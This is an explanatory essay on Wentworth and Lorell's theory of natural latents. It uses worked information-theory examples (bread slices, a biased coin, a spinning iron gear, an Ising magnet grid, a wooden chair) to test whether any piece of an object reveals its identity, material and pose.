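# Does every piece of an object carry the same information? Testing identity, material and pose as natural latents

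## Natural latents and the claim about pieces of an object

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything the pieces of a system have in common and that an observer can work out from any single piece. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea in a series of essays and then a 2025 paper, as part of an attempt to explain why different minds so often arrive at the same concepts. Their usual example is temperature. Two well-separated pockets of gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, which a thermometer in either pocket can measure. Once an observer knows the temperature, the motion of molecules in one pocket doesn't help predict the motion of molecules in the other.

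Solid objects also look like good candidates. Wentworth and Lorell have used a gear, a chair and a painted bicycle as examples, each time remarking that a small part is enough to recover a fact about the whole object. A related but much broader claim is that any sufficiently large piece of an ordinary object carries nearly the same information about the object's identity, material and pose (its position and orientation in space). A piece here is a connected region of the object, such as a cube of metal or a length of chair leg. Whether the broader claim holds depends on what "nearly the same information" means, and information theory has more than one definition.

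### Two slices of a loaf

Someone cuts two slices, well apart, from a loaf of bread that is equally likely to be rye or wheat. Anyone who looks at a slice can see whether it is rye or wheat and whether it has an air hole in the middle. Each slice has a hole with probability one half, independently of the other slices.

The entropy of a variable, written H, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to determine its value. A slice has an entropy of 2 bits, one for the kind of bread and one for the hole. Someone who has seen the other slice already knows the kind of bread and needs only 1 more bit, which is the conditional entropy, H(X1|X2) = 1. The 1 bit saved is the mutual information of the two slices, I(X1;X2), and it is the same whichever slice is seen first.

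Now suppose the baker announces the kind of bread beforehand. A hole in one slice then leaves the chance of a hole in the other at one half, so the slices are conditionally independent given the kind. In symbols, I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0, where Λ is the kind, rye or wheat. Λ is a latent, a variable that an observer introduces to explain observations but doesn't observe directly.

For a general object, let X1 to Xn be whatever an observer could measure in each of its n pieces. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) puts two conditions on Λ. Mediation requires the pieces to be independent of one another given Λ. Its error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in bits of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the true distribution and one in which the pieces are independent given Λ. With two pieces, this equals I(X1;X2|Λ). Redundancy requires each piece alone to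 determine Λ, and its error is H(Λ|Xi), the number of bits about Λ still unknown after observing piece i. The kind of bread has zero error on both conditions, so it is an exact natural latent over the slices.

Satisfying only one of the conditions is easy but not useful. A constant, such as "this is an object", can be inferred from any piece but explains nothing. A description of every atom in the object explains everything but can't be inferred from any single piece.

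Exact cases are rare outside textbooks. Suppose the light is so poor that an observer mistakes rye for wheat, or wheat for rye, in one slice out of ten. The mistakes are independent, so the mediation error stays at zero, but one slice now leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the bread, while both slices together leave 0.26. The difference of 0.21 bits is more relevant than the 0.47 to whether a slice carries "nearly the same information" as the loaf.

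### Three readings of redundancy

The literature on natural latents uses the word redundancy for three conditions, and an object can meet one of them while it fails another.

The 2025 paper requires each piece to determine Λ by itself, so H(Λ|Xi) must be small. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a 2024 essay by the same pair, requires any one piece to give approximately the same information about Λ as all the pieces together. The error is then I(Λ;X|Xi), where X is the whole object. This is the number of bits about Λ that the rest of the object would add for someone who has already examined piece i. The 2024 condition matches the literal meaning of "nearly the same information", and it can hold even if nobody can work out Λ at all, from a piece or from the whole.

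A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 essay about how these conditions relate, supplied a good example. The temperature of a room affects whether the mirror fogs and whether a person in the room has goose pimples. Someone who has looked at the mirror learns nearly nothing more about the temperature by looking at the skin. Yet the temperature itself remains unknown to within many degrees. (As another commenter pointed out, this works only if the fog and the goose pimples change over at about the same temperature.)

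A simple identity connects the two errors:

H(Λ|Xi) = H(Λ|X) + I(Λ;X|Xi)

The doubt about Λ that remains after observing a piece equals the doubt that remains after observing the whole object, plus the shortfall. For the bread in poor light, this is 0.47 = 0.26 + 0.21. If a piece determines Λ, no doubt remains, so the shortfall is zero and the piece matches the whole object. But a piece can match the whole object without determining Λ, because the whole object may leave the same doubt.

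Weak redundancy is a much laxer condition. It requires only that the remaining pieces together determine Λ when any one piece is lost. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, also from 2024, describes this version as mathematically cleaner, but with weaker numerical bounds and less intuitive arguments. If someone chips any one cubic centimetre off a marble bust, the rest still shows whose portrait it is, though hardly any cubic centimetre does so alone. Nearly every familiar object passes a similar test. The claim about pieces is interesting because it requires each single piece to determine Λ, and "redundancy" without qualification has this stronger meaning from here on.

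### What a biased coin shows

Wentworth and Lorell often use the example of a coin of unknown bias, which separates the readings. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them, but with only three flips it fails the redundancy condition. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* argues that three flips have no natural latent. Any candidate would have to be determined by the first flip alone, so it could hold at most one bit, which would have to be the result of that flip. But the second and third flips don't reveal that result.

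If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, one flip gives 0.28 bits of information about the bias and two thousand flips give about 4.9, so a single flip carries only a small fraction of the total. The essays fix this by treating the first thousand flips as one piece and the second thousand as another. Each batch gives about 4.4 bits, nine-tenths of what both give together. Weak redundancy already held for single flips, since leaving out one of the two thousand loses less than a thousandth of a bit. Grouping turns it into the stronger kind because, with only two pieces, leaving one out means relying on the other alone.

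Even so, neither batch determines the bias. A thousand flips of a nearly fair coin locate it to within about 0.016 but leave its further decimals undetermined, so the entropy that remains in the exact bias is infinite. The shortfall is only half a bit, so the two stricter readings give completely different results here.

A batch of flips can determine Λ if Λ is coarse enough. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of the median of a batch of a thousand flips, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Given the other batch, the entropy of that median is 0.058 bits. The two batches disagree only when the coin's bias is within roughly 0.03 of one half. About 6 per cent of coins fall in that range, and for them the entropy is close to one bit.

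The coarser variable, however, misses most of the information the two batches share. The median accounts for less than one of the roughly 3.9 bits they share, which leaves a mediation error of about 2.9 bits. Proposing "red" instead of the exact shade as the latent for a painted surface involves the same tradeoff.

For objects, it matters that the half-bit shortfall depends on the share of the whole that one piece makes up. Making the batches larger doesn't reduce it, because doubling the data always narrows an estimate by the same factor. With k equal batches, one batch falls about ½ log₂ k bits short of the total, which is half a bit for two batches, 1.7 bits for ten and 5 bits for a thousand.

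A numerical check in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* has the same pattern. It uses a hidden quantity with a standard deviation of 1 and 24 measurements of it, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. A single measurement carries 2.139 bits less information about the hidden quantity than all 24 together, while leaving one measurement out loses only 0.030 bits. When the measurements are split into two groups of twelve, each group carries 0.49 bits less than the full set.

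So a small piece of an object that gives a noisy measurement of some continuous quantity will always carry several bits less information about it than the whole object does, however good the measurement is. Five bits amount to a factor of about thirty in precision, but the extra precision often has little use if the piece already gives the quantity very precisely. Still, we can't judge whether the piece carries "nearly the same information" until we decide how precisely to measure Λ.

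### Why both conditions matter together

The main theorem of the 2025 paper is called "Mediator Determines Redund", where a redund is anything that satisfies redundancy. If Λ mediates between the pieces, and each of those pieces alone determines some other variable Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′.

For two pieces, X1 and X2, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains this by picturing Λ as a pipe between them, the only route by which information can pass from one to the other. If both pieces contain the value of Λ′, that value must have gone through the pipe.

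The argument survives approximation, and the errors simply add. Write ε_med for the mediation error of Λ and ε_red for the redundancy error of Λ′, and suppose an observer knows Λ but is still unsure of Λ′. Since X1 nearly fixes Λ′, all but ε_red of that doubt is information which Λ′ shares with X1. Since X2 nearly fixes Λ′ as well, whatever X1 shares with Λ′ it must also share with X2, up to another ε_red. And given Λ, the two pieces share no more than ε_med. Hence

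H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

For the coin, the bias mediates exactly and the median has a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

A natural latent plays both roles, so the theorem applies to it in both directions. Any other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest variable that explains what the pieces share. It also determines every other redundant variable, so it is the largest variable that can be read off every piece. Two natural latents over the same pieces therefore determine each other, so there is only one up to relabelling.

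Wentworth and Lorell use this to say when two observers, Alice and Bob, can translate each other's concepts. Alice and Bob may think in different terms, but they divide the system into the same pieces, make the same predictions about those pieces, and each have latents that explain all the interaction between the pieces. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's latent, whatever Bob's latent is.

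Conversely, translation is guaranteed only if Alice's latent is redundant. Bob can use the raw contents of X1 as his latent, because X1 trivially mediates between itself and X2. A guarantee that covers every mediating latent Bob could choose must cover this one, so Alice's latent has to follow from X1 alone. By the same reasoning, it has to follow from X2 alone.

If a chair's pose is a natural latent over its pieces, then anyone who correctly predicts how those pieces behave and explains all their agreement must include the pose in their account, even if they have no word for it. This guarantee weakens as the errors grow. A mediation error of 0.1 bits and a redundancy error of 0.2 bits allow a discrepancy of half a bit, which is a lot for a latent with only two values.

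### When no piece determines the latent

The theorem requires each piece to nearly determine the latent. Many plausible latents for objects are instead like the room temperature in the bathroom, where each piece tells us as much about the latent as the whole does, but even the whole doesn't determine it. Wentworth and Lorell call these latents stochastic, and call a latent deterministic if each piece nearly determines it. If the existence of a stochastic latent always implied the existence of a deterministic one, we could get the theorem's benefits by showing that each piece carries only slightly less information about the latent than the whole.

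In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof of the claim in its title. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step, which the authors couldn't repair. In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof for the case of two pieces, written with the help of language models and checked by computer in the proof language Lean. It shows that for any stochastic latent there is a deterministic one whose errors sum to at most a constant times the sum of the stochastic latent's errors. Contributors soon reduced the constant from 1771 to 96, and it cannot go below 1.948.

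Even a factor of 96 is too large to help much with objects. A stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic one with a total error under 0.96 bits, but if the two pieces share less information than that, a constant would do as well. The result does establish the principle that an approximate stochastic latent guarantees an approximate deterministic one. The deterministic latent may also be coarser than the original. In the bathroom, it would be roughly "warm enough for the mirror to fog, or not", and for an object whose exact shade no piece reveals, it might be a broad band of colour.

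### Observers who almost agree

The translation result also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample showing that nearly the same predictions are not enough. Suppose a system has two pieces, each holding a string of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the strings are identical, Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, and each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2^50. About 50 bits of evidence would switch either of them to the other's view, which is very little compared with the two million bits in the system. Yet Alice's natural latent is the string and Bob's is empty, each with an error of around a billionth of a bit, so their latents differ by a million bits.

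It is debatable how much this matters. Alice and Bob are close only in Kullback–Leibler divergence. They disagree about nearly everything they expect to find when comparing the two strings, unlike two people who both expect the legs of a chair to move together. Several commenters on the essay doubted that a good theory should give a pair like Alice and Bob the same concepts.

Still, the example rules out any general bound on how much latents can differ when observers' predictions differ slightly, so approximate agreement between observers does not imply a shared latent. The authors later partly fixed this by bounding the mismatch between observers for one particular latent, built by redrawing each piece at random from its distribution given all the others. That bound worsens in proportion to the number of pieces.

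### From the gear to the bicycle

The claim about objects is older than the term "natural latent". In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth asked what makes a gear's rotation speed a good abstraction, and answered that "I could precisely estimate it from any of the little patches" of metal. This describes redundancy in the strict sense, but the essay's mathematics uses a weaker definition. It defines redundant information as whatever survives when one discards one piece's state, redraws it from its distribution given all the others, and repeats this many times with different pieces. This is weaker because each redraw can use information from the entire rest of the gear.

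The redrawing also uses the observer's probabilities. A commenter objected that the resulting abstractions would then depend on the observer, which is at odds with calling them natural. The later requirement that observers make the same predictions is in effect a concession to this objection.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses the strict reading in its main text, where an observer can infer the latent from "any individual part". (In these essays "part" usually means what "piece" means here.) In its chair example, an observer who knows the chair's geometry can roughly infer its position and orientation from any part. Given that position and orientation, the parts are independent "under that mental model", which ignores sound and heat. The essay includes the condition on size in another example, a grid of small magnets whose common direction an observer can estimate from any "large-enough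 chunk". It also says that a dog's face, fur, genome or bark is each enough to tell that something is a dog. These are properties of the animal, and several have no particular place in its body, so the example does not amount to a claim that any sizeable region of a dog reveals the species.

Colour was proposed later and more tentatively. In August 2024, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* opened with the thought that the redness of a car "seems like maybe a natural latent" over its parts. The 2025 paper made a bicycle its canonical example of redundancy. The bicycle's colour qualifies to the extent that an observer can recover it "from any one of the little patches". These are patches of a picture, and one can easily show the wall behind the spokes. The example illustrates only redundancy, and the paper doesn't assert that the colour explains everything the patches have in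 common.

Wentworth and Lorell claim, for particular objects and under stated idealisations, that small pieces reveal speed, pose or colour. They do not claim that one piece reveals identity, material and pose together, or that this holds for ordinary objects in general, and they do not say how many bits a typical piece would miss. Those are extensions of their work. They are natural ones, since the essays move easily from one example to the next, but a failure would count against the extensions and not against the theorems.

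### The claim in testable form

Let B stand for background knowledge, whatever the observer knows before looking at any piece. For a given object and a given Λ, the claim is that every piece above some size satisfies

H(Λ|Xi,B) ≤ ε

and that two such pieces, some distance apart, satisfy

I(X1;X2|Λ,B) ≤ ε

for some small ε. Two pieces at a time are enough for the mediation test, because the theorem needs no more than two. The redundancy test has to range over every piece of the required size, or the word "any" has no force. Where no piece determines Λ, the shortfall I(Λ;X|Xi,B) shows whether the piece is at fault or whether the whole object would have left the same doubt.

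Identity, material and pose can be tested separately for redundancy. If a piece leaves at most ε of uncertainty about each property, it leaves at most 3ε about all three together. Mediation can't be tested one property at a time. Two pieces of a blue chair still share information about its pose once the colour is known, so colour alone will fail as a mediator however uniform the paint. A fair test either treats all the shared properties as a single Λ or moves the ones not being tested into B.

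The formulas leave the tester four choices, each of which can decide the outcome. One is which pieces to compare. Neighbouring pieces of almost anything affect each other in ways that no property of the whole explains, as when a scratch runs across the boundary between them. The approach in the essays is to choose pieces that are far apart, with the expectation that most such choices will give the same latent.

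Larger pieces make redundancy easier to satisfy, but the claim becomes trivial once a piece is most of the object. A size threshold is therefore meaningful only if it is small relative to the whole, and it may well differ between pose and identity.

Unless it is controlled for, an observer's background knowledge can supply nearly all the information that a piece appears to carry. An observer who knows a chair's exact shape, and which part of the chair a piece is, can recover the pose from a splinter of leg, but one who knows only that the object is furniture cannot. If the observer already knows the object's colour, no piece can add anything about it, so redundancy holds trivially, with zero error.

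An error in bits means little unless it is compared with the initial entropy of Λ. Half a bit is small for a pose specified to the millimetre but large for a choice between rye and wheat. The error is also an average. The coin's 0.058 bits came from many cases with almost no uncertainty and a few with nearly a full bit. Similarly, a piece of an object can have a small average error but regularly mislead about one uncommon kind of object.

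## A spinning gear: rotation speed read from any piece of metal

Every piece of a rigid gear must turn at the same rate, so rotation speed should be an easy test of the claim. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth imagines an observer who measures the position and velocity of every atom in a few pieces of a gear's surface, each about a nanometre wide and containing about a hundred atoms. Heat makes the atoms jitter in all directions, but they also share the gear's motion. Averaging over the atoms in one piece cancels part of the jitter and leaves an estimate of the gear's speed. Wentworth calls this estimate reasonably precise, but it is useless for pieces that small. The example works well for larger pieces that are still too small to see.

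### Discard, redraw, repeat

The 2022 essay defines redundant information as whatever remains after an observer repeatedly discards the record of one piece and redraws it using the others. For the gear, each new record has the right average speed, because the other pieces reveal it, but most of its jitter is new.

Information survives endless redrawing only if each redraw copies it perfectly. The smallest example is a coin and a written note of how it landed. If the note is always right, redrawing either one from the other gives the same result, so the result survives any number of redraws. If the note is wrong one time in ten, each round has roughly a 20 per cent chance of losing the original result, and after a hundred rounds almost no information about it remains.

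No piece of a gear gives a perfect reading, so what matters is how slowly the information disappears under repeated resampling. Wentworth works this out for a stick measured N times with a typical error of σ. Each round of resampling redraws the length from the measurements and then the measurements from the length, which shifts the estimate slightly. After T rounds, the estimate has drifted by about σ√(2T/N), so it barely moves while T is much smaller than N but loses all connection to the original once T is much larger. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique of this research, identifies the procedure as essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw random samples from a complicated distribution. Statisticians usually want the influence of the starting point to fade quickly, whereas Wentworth is interested in the information that fades slowly.

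*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* shortens the procedure to a single pass. The observer redraws each piece once from the original records of the others, and uses all the replacements together as the latent. The essay proves that, for three or more pieces, if any latent has small errors, the errors of this one are only moderately larger. So if this latent has large errors, no latent has small ones. For the 24 noisy measurements described earlier, the replacements have a redundancy error of 2.13 bits, so for every latent, nine times the mediation error plus seven times the redundancy error is at least 2.13 bits.

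### From shell to shell

The main result of the 2022 essay is that pieces far enough apart are independent once the observer knows everything that survives the redrawing. The essay builds on Wentworth's earlier essay, *The Telephone Theorem*.

Any small piece of the gear deep in the metal is surrounded by shells of metal, each enclosing the last. Atoms push only on their neighbours, so any information a distant piece carries about the middle one must have passed through every shell between them. The amount of information can't grow from one shell to the next or fall below zero, so the losses must eventually become negligible. From then on each shell passes on nearly everything it receives, which requires some quantity, such as rotation speed, to have the same value in each shell as in the next. Anything the observer can compute from each of many separate shells survives redrawing, because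 the observer can still compute it from the others when one is gone. The information that reaches a distant piece therefore consists of quantities that survive redrawing, and once the observer knows those quantities, distant pieces provide no further information about each other.

The shells don't have to match exactly. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new strings to the length of an old one, with a small random error in each, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Individual strings become less accurate with each generation, but the errors in later generations largely cancel in the average. Even after endless copying, the average is as good a guide to the original length as a single first-generation copy. Averages also carry the information about the gear's speed, since no single atom has that speed.

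The 2022 derivation of independence depends on an intermediate theorem, which says that pieces still interact only through their neighbours once the surviving information is known. According to *Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth has said that the proof of this theorem is incorrect. The critique's appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, adds that the Telephone Theorem places no limit on how much information survives. The theorem would hold equally well in a material where every detail travelled any distance without loss, so it doesn't explain why most details fade in iron while the rotation speed survives. The explanation has to come from the properties of iron.

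### How large a piece has to be

An iron gear 4 cm across, at room temperature, turns about eight times a second when its rim moves at 1 m/s. In classical equilibrium, an atom's thermal velocity along any one axis follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(kT/m), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and m the atom's mass. For iron, kT is 4.05 × 10⁻²¹ joules and m is 9.27 × 10⁻²⁶ kg, so the standard deviation is about 210 m/s. The average over N atoms has an error of about 210/√N m/s.

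A hundred atoms therefore give the rim speed to within 21 m/s, which is 21 times the rim speed itself. To reduce the error to 0.01 m/s, the observer needs (210/0.01)² atoms, or about 440 million. Iron has 85 atoms per cubic nanometre, so these would fill a cube 173 nanometres wide. The last column below assumes that the observer's initial uncertainty about the rim speed has a standard deviation of 1 m/s.

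| Atoms in the piece | Width of the cube | Error in rim speed | Information about rim speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 nm | 21 m/s | 0.002 bits |
| 44,000 | 8 nm | 1 m/s | 0.5 bits |
| 4.4 million | 37 nm | 0.1 m/s | 3.3 bits |
| 440 million | 173 nm | 0.01 m/s | 6.6 bits |
| 44 billion | 804 nm | 0.001 m/s | 10 bits |

The figures assume perfect instruments and an observation at a single instant. Quantum effects raise the thermal velocity of a single iron atom by about 5 per cent at room temperature, and they matter even less for the average over a large piece.

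They also assume that the observer knows where the piece sits. *Natural Abstractions* points out that turning a piece's velocity into a rotation speed requires its distance from the axis. A piece 2 mm from the axis moves at a tenth of the rim speed, so it needs a hundred times as many atoms for the same accuracy, which makes the cube nearly five times as wide. An observer who doesn't know the distance can still use the velocity differences across the piece, because each piece turns about its own centre at the same rate as the gear. But these differences are so small in a tiny cube that getting the rotation speed to within 1 per cent takes a cube about 26 micrometres wide, compared with 0.17 micrometres for a piece at the rim when the distance is known.

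Even the 0.17-micrometre cube carries much less information about the speed than the whole gear does. The cube provides 6.6 bits, while a cubic centimetre of iron near the rim provides about 30, enough to determine the speed to within a billionth of a metre per second. Few purposes need the extra precision, so a sensible Λ is the speed rounded to, say, the nearest 0.1 m/s. The cube then reduces the uncertainty about Λ from 5.4 bits to 0.26 on average, and nearly all of what remains comes from speeds close to the border between two rounded values. A cube 0.8 micrometres wide leaves 0.026 bits.

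As with the coin, rounding loses some of the information the pieces share. Even given the rounded speed, two of the smaller cubes still share about 1.1 bits of information about where the speed lies within its 0.1 m/s interval.

The resampling test is far more lenient. A cubic centimetre of iron contains about 850 billion billion pieces of a hundred atoms. By the formula for the stick, redrawing all of them once shifts the speed by about a billionth of a metre per second, and a shift of 0.01 m/s would take around a hundred trillion rounds. Yet an observer with only one of those pieces is wrong by 21 m/s. Passing the test is therefore evidence only of weak redundancy.

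### Watching for longer

An observer who can watch a piece for some time needs far fewer atoms to measure the rotation speed, because thermal motion only moves an atom back and forth around a fixed place in the crystal, while the gear's rotation carries it steadily forward. At room temperature, an iron atom is typically within about 7 picometres (trillionths of a metre) of its place along any axis, however fast it is moving at a given moment.

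Suppose the observer measures an atom's position twice and divides the distance moved by the time between the measurements. The jitter adds an error of about 10 picometres to the distance, however long the wait, because the atom keeps returning to its place in the metal. The error in the speed is therefore inversely proportional to the waiting time, so it falls faster than the error from averaging independent measurements, which shrinks with the square root of their number. After one nanosecond, the error is 0.01 m/s, and the single atom has given as much information about the speed as 440 million atoms observed at one instant. Waiting helps less in a liquid or a gas, where atoms wander off.

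In practice, nearly any piece of a gear that someone could hold or see is large enough. The hundred-atom pieces in Wentworth's example would also be large enough if the observer measured them over a short time rather than at a single instant.

### Pieces that touch

Between pieces that touch, the rotation speed doesn't come close to satisfying mediation.

In classical equilibrium, even neighbouring atoms have independent velocities at a single instant once the observer knows how the gear is turning. Their positions are still correlated, because an atom that strays to the left pushes its left-hand neighbour the same way. Two touching pieces therefore share information about how the metal is bent and squeezed along their common boundary. A face of the 0.17-micrometre cube has nearly 600,000 atoms. If each shared only a tenth of a bit with the atom opposite, two touching cubes would share about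 60,000 bits that the rotation speed doesn't explain.

Leaving a gap between the pieces removes most of this. In an elastic solid, the correlation between the displacements of two atoms falls roughly in inverse proportion to the distance between them, and the information they share is roughly proportional to the square of that correlation. If the displacements of two atoms along one axis have a correlation of 0.5, the atoms share 0.2 bits, which drops to 0.002 bits at ten times the distance. For larger pieces, the gap has to be wide compared with the pieces.

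The Telephone Theorem doesn't give the width of the gap needed between pieces, because it describes what happens as the distance goes to infinity. *Natural Abstractions* raises this objection using a gear, whose speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but is lost in the noise for anyone in another galaxy. A useful gap has to fit inside the gear, and its size depends on the physics of the metal and how long the observer watches. Sound travels about 6 micrometres through iron in a nanosecond, so if the observer watches for a nanosecond, the same vibration can pass through two pieces that are closer together than that. Watching for longer allows the speed to be read from smaller pieces, but the gap between them must be wider.

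Redrawing one piece at a time doesn't reliably filter out these local details either. The *Overview* gives the extreme example of a system in which every variable appears exactly twice. When one copy is redrawn, the other restores it, so everything counts as redundant even though each detail is in only two places. The *Overview* suggests redrawing several pieces at once, which would erase anything that only a few neighbours share.

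Pieces of the gear share some information, such as temperature, however far apart they are. The velocities of a hundred atoms at one instant give almost no information about the rim speed, but their spread gives the temperature to within about 8 per cent, or 24 degrees, and the rest of the gear is normally at the same temperature. A gear that has just been struck also rings, and the vibration moves the whole gear at once. Wentworth's conclusion that distant pieces are independent given the rotation assumes that the rotation is the only thing the redrawing leaves unchanged. For a real gear, temperature and any ringing have to be included in Λ or in the background knowledge B.

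### Magnets on a grid

The grid of small magnets that Wentworth and Lorell use as an example is the Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet. Each small magnet points up or down and makes its neighbours more likely to point the same way. If this influence is weak compared with the disturbance from heat, distant regions are independent, so the natural latent is empty. If the influence is strong, most of the magnets line up, even across distant regions, and the latent is the direction that most of them share.

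How reliably one magnet indicates that direction depends on the temperature. According to the exact solution of the model, at 12 per cent below the temperature where the common direction disappears, a magnet points with the majority 96 per cent of the time, so seeing one magnet leaves 0.26 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. At less than 1 per cent below, a magnet points with the majority 84 per cent of the time, and 0.64 bits remain. Looking at a few more magnets nearby doesn't help much this close to that temperature, because those pointing the wrong way form large clusters. A piece has to be much wider than the clusters before the observer can rely on its majority, so the minimum size of a reliable piece changes with temperature even though the grid stays the same.

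As with the metal, the regions need space between them, because neighbouring magnets influence each other directly. Unlike the gear's latent, the magnet's latent has only two values and needs no rounding, so making the regions larger and moving them further apart brings both errors close to zero at the same time.

Heating the grid past the transition changes its natural latent from the common direction to nothing. Wentworth and Lorell treat such a switch as the defining feature of a phase change. Melting the gear would have a similar effect, since the pieces of iron would no longer have to turn at the same speed.

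## A wooden chair: position and orientation read from any part

A gear on a fixed axle can only turn, so one number describes its motion. A chair can also move around a room and tilt, so its pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Wentworth and Lorell still expect every part of a wooden chair to reveal roughly all six, because the parts move together.

They also give the chair a second natural latent, its shape. All the parts share the same pose at any one moment, and that pose changes whenever someone moves the chair, while the shape stays the same over time. On their account, these two latents make the chair a single object, and treating it as one rigid thing becomes less useful the less well the underlying assumptions hold.

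### Shape over time, pose over space

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, give a fuller version of the argument for a teacup. They imagine a simulation that records the position and orientation of every particle in the cup at every moment. If the cup never bends or vibrates, almost all of this record is redundant. It can be rebuilt from the path of one reference particle, which they call the trajectory, and the starting place of every other particle relative to that one, which they call the geometry. For 1,000 particles at 1,000 moments, the full record has 6 million numbers and the short version about 12,000.

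The test for geometry divides the record by time, so each "piece" is the state of the whole cup at one moment. The shape doesn't change, so any single moment reveals it (redundancy). If the cup moves around randomly for long enough, its early position doesn't help predict its position much later, so the two moments have only the shape in common (mediation).

The trajectory test divides the record by particle. Any one particle's path gives the path of the whole cup. An observer who knows the trajectory and the geometry can calculate every particle's path, so the paths share no further information. Mediation holds here only because a perfectly rigid cup has no other motion. A real chair does have other motion, so the mediation condition needs to be tested there.

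The argument about time also needs the object to move. Specifying a chair's position on the floor of a 4 by 5 metre room to the nearest centimetre takes 17.6 bits. If nobody moves the chair between breakfast and supper, its states at those two times share all 17.6 bits as well as its shape. The moments compared must be far enough apart that the earlier position gives no information about the later one, which is impossible for a pew bolted to a church floor.

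The two latents also require different observations. An observer can read the shape at any moment, but only by seeing the whole chair, because one leg doesn't reveal the height of the backrest.

### The rigid-body equation

For a rigid object, the location of any point follows from the pose:

y = Rp + t

Here p is the point's position on the chair, measured from a fixed origin such as the centre of the seat. R is the rotation that turns the chair from a standard orientation to its present one, t is the origin's location in the room, and y is the point's location in the room.

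An observer who looks at a piece measures y for the points in it and wants to find R and t. One point gives three of the six numbers needed, but the chair could still be turned any way about that point. A second point adds only two more, because its distance from the first is already known, and the chair could still rotate around the line through both. A third point off that line determines the pose. Even a splinter contains three such points, as long as the observer can tell them apart, which is impossible on a perfectly round knob.

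The observer can't get p from the measurement, so it has to come from background knowledge of the chair's shape and, less obviously, of the piece's place within it. Wentworth and Lorell's chair example is explicit about the need to know the shape, and *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* says that the trajectory may be natural only conditional on the geometry.

Suppose a chair has four identical legs at the corners of a 40 cm square. An observer sees 5 cm of one leg and measures its position and orientation perfectly, but doesn't know which leg it is. The centre of the seat could be in any of four positions, each 28 cm from the leg. If all four are equally likely, even this perfect measurement leaves log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the chair's pose. The uncertainty is smaller if something else, such as a wall just behind the leg, rules out some of the positions.

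The uncertainty can also be larger. If two people are carrying the chair and its legs are plain and 45 cm long, the piece might come from anywhere along a leg. That leaves a 40 cm range of possible positions for the chair, which adds 8.6 bits of uncertainty at millimetre resolution. When the chair stands on a level floor, you can tell where along the leg the piece came from by its height above the floor.

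The formula H(Λ|Xi,B) assumes that the observer knows which piece Xi is. The condition can therefore hold exactly even for a chair whose pose nobody could work out from an unlabelled piece of leg.

### Short pieces and long ones

Even with the right label, an observer can determine the chair's orientation less precisely from a small piece than from a large one. If the observer locates each end of a 5 cm piece to within 0.5 mm, with independent errors, the error in the position of one end relative to the other is √2 × 0.5 mm, or 0.71 mm. Over a length of 50 mm, that is an angular error of about 0.014 radians, or 0.8 degrees, which shifts the estimated position of a point 1 metre away by about 14 mm.

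The table gives the same calculation for other lengths. Its last column compares each piece with two marks a metre apart, measured equally well.

| Length of piece | Error in angle | Error 1 m away | Shortfall per angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 4.1° | 71 mm | 6.6 bits |
| 5 cm | 0.8° | 14 mm | 4.3 bits |
| 20 cm | 0.2° | 3.5 mm | 2.3 bits |
| 45 cm | 0.09° | 1.6 mm | 1.2 bits |

The positions of a piece's two ends determine two of the three orientation angles, so the 5 cm piece falls 8.6 bits short for those two angles combined. How precisely a piece determines the third angle, rotation about its length, depends on its thickness.

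Measuring more points improves the estimate most for long pieces. If the observer measures a point every millimetre, again with independent errors of 0.5 mm, they can use the 5 cm piece to locate a point 1 metre away to within 4.8 mm. With a whole 45 cm leg, they can locate it to within 0.18 mm, because the leg has more points, spread over a greater length.

How accurately a piece of a given size locates the rest of the chair also depends on where the piece is. In a chair 90 cm high with a seat 40 cm square, the far corner of the backrest is about 106 cm from a front foot, so an estimate from a 5 cm piece at the foot misplaces that corner by 15 mm. Every corner of the chair is within about 53 cm of the middle of the seat, so the same error in angle from a piece there misplaces the farthest corners by about half as much.

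The 5 cm piece therefore fails if "nearly the same information" is taken literally. It is still good enough for most purposes, since people can still sit on a chair that is 14 mm from where they expected it. As with the gear's speed, the answer depends on how finely Λ is defined. If Λ is the direction the chair faces to the nearest 10 degrees, it has 36 values and an entropy of 5.2 bits. Observing a 5 cm length of the horizontal rail under the seat reduces that uncertainty to about 0.2 bits.

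### What the pose leaves unexplained

Wentworth and Lorell's simple model of the chair ignores sound and heat. In a real chair, the pieces share several things besides the pose.

Bending is one way that parts of a chair can share information that the pose doesn't explain. The rails under the seat all sag when someone sits down, and they sag more under a heavier sitter. Suppose two rails sag by the same amount, which varies between sitters with a standard deviation of 1 mm. If we measure each rail to within 0.5 mm, the two measurements share 0.74 bits beyond what the pose explains. With measurements ten times as precise, they share 3.8 bits. Better instruments therefore reduce the redundancy error but increase the mediation error.

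A loose joint weakens both conditions. If one leg wobbles by 2 degrees, the pieces of that leg share an angle to the seat that isn't part of the chair's pose. An observer who infers the pose from that leg can also misplace a point 1 metre away by up to 35 mm, however carefully they measure the leg.

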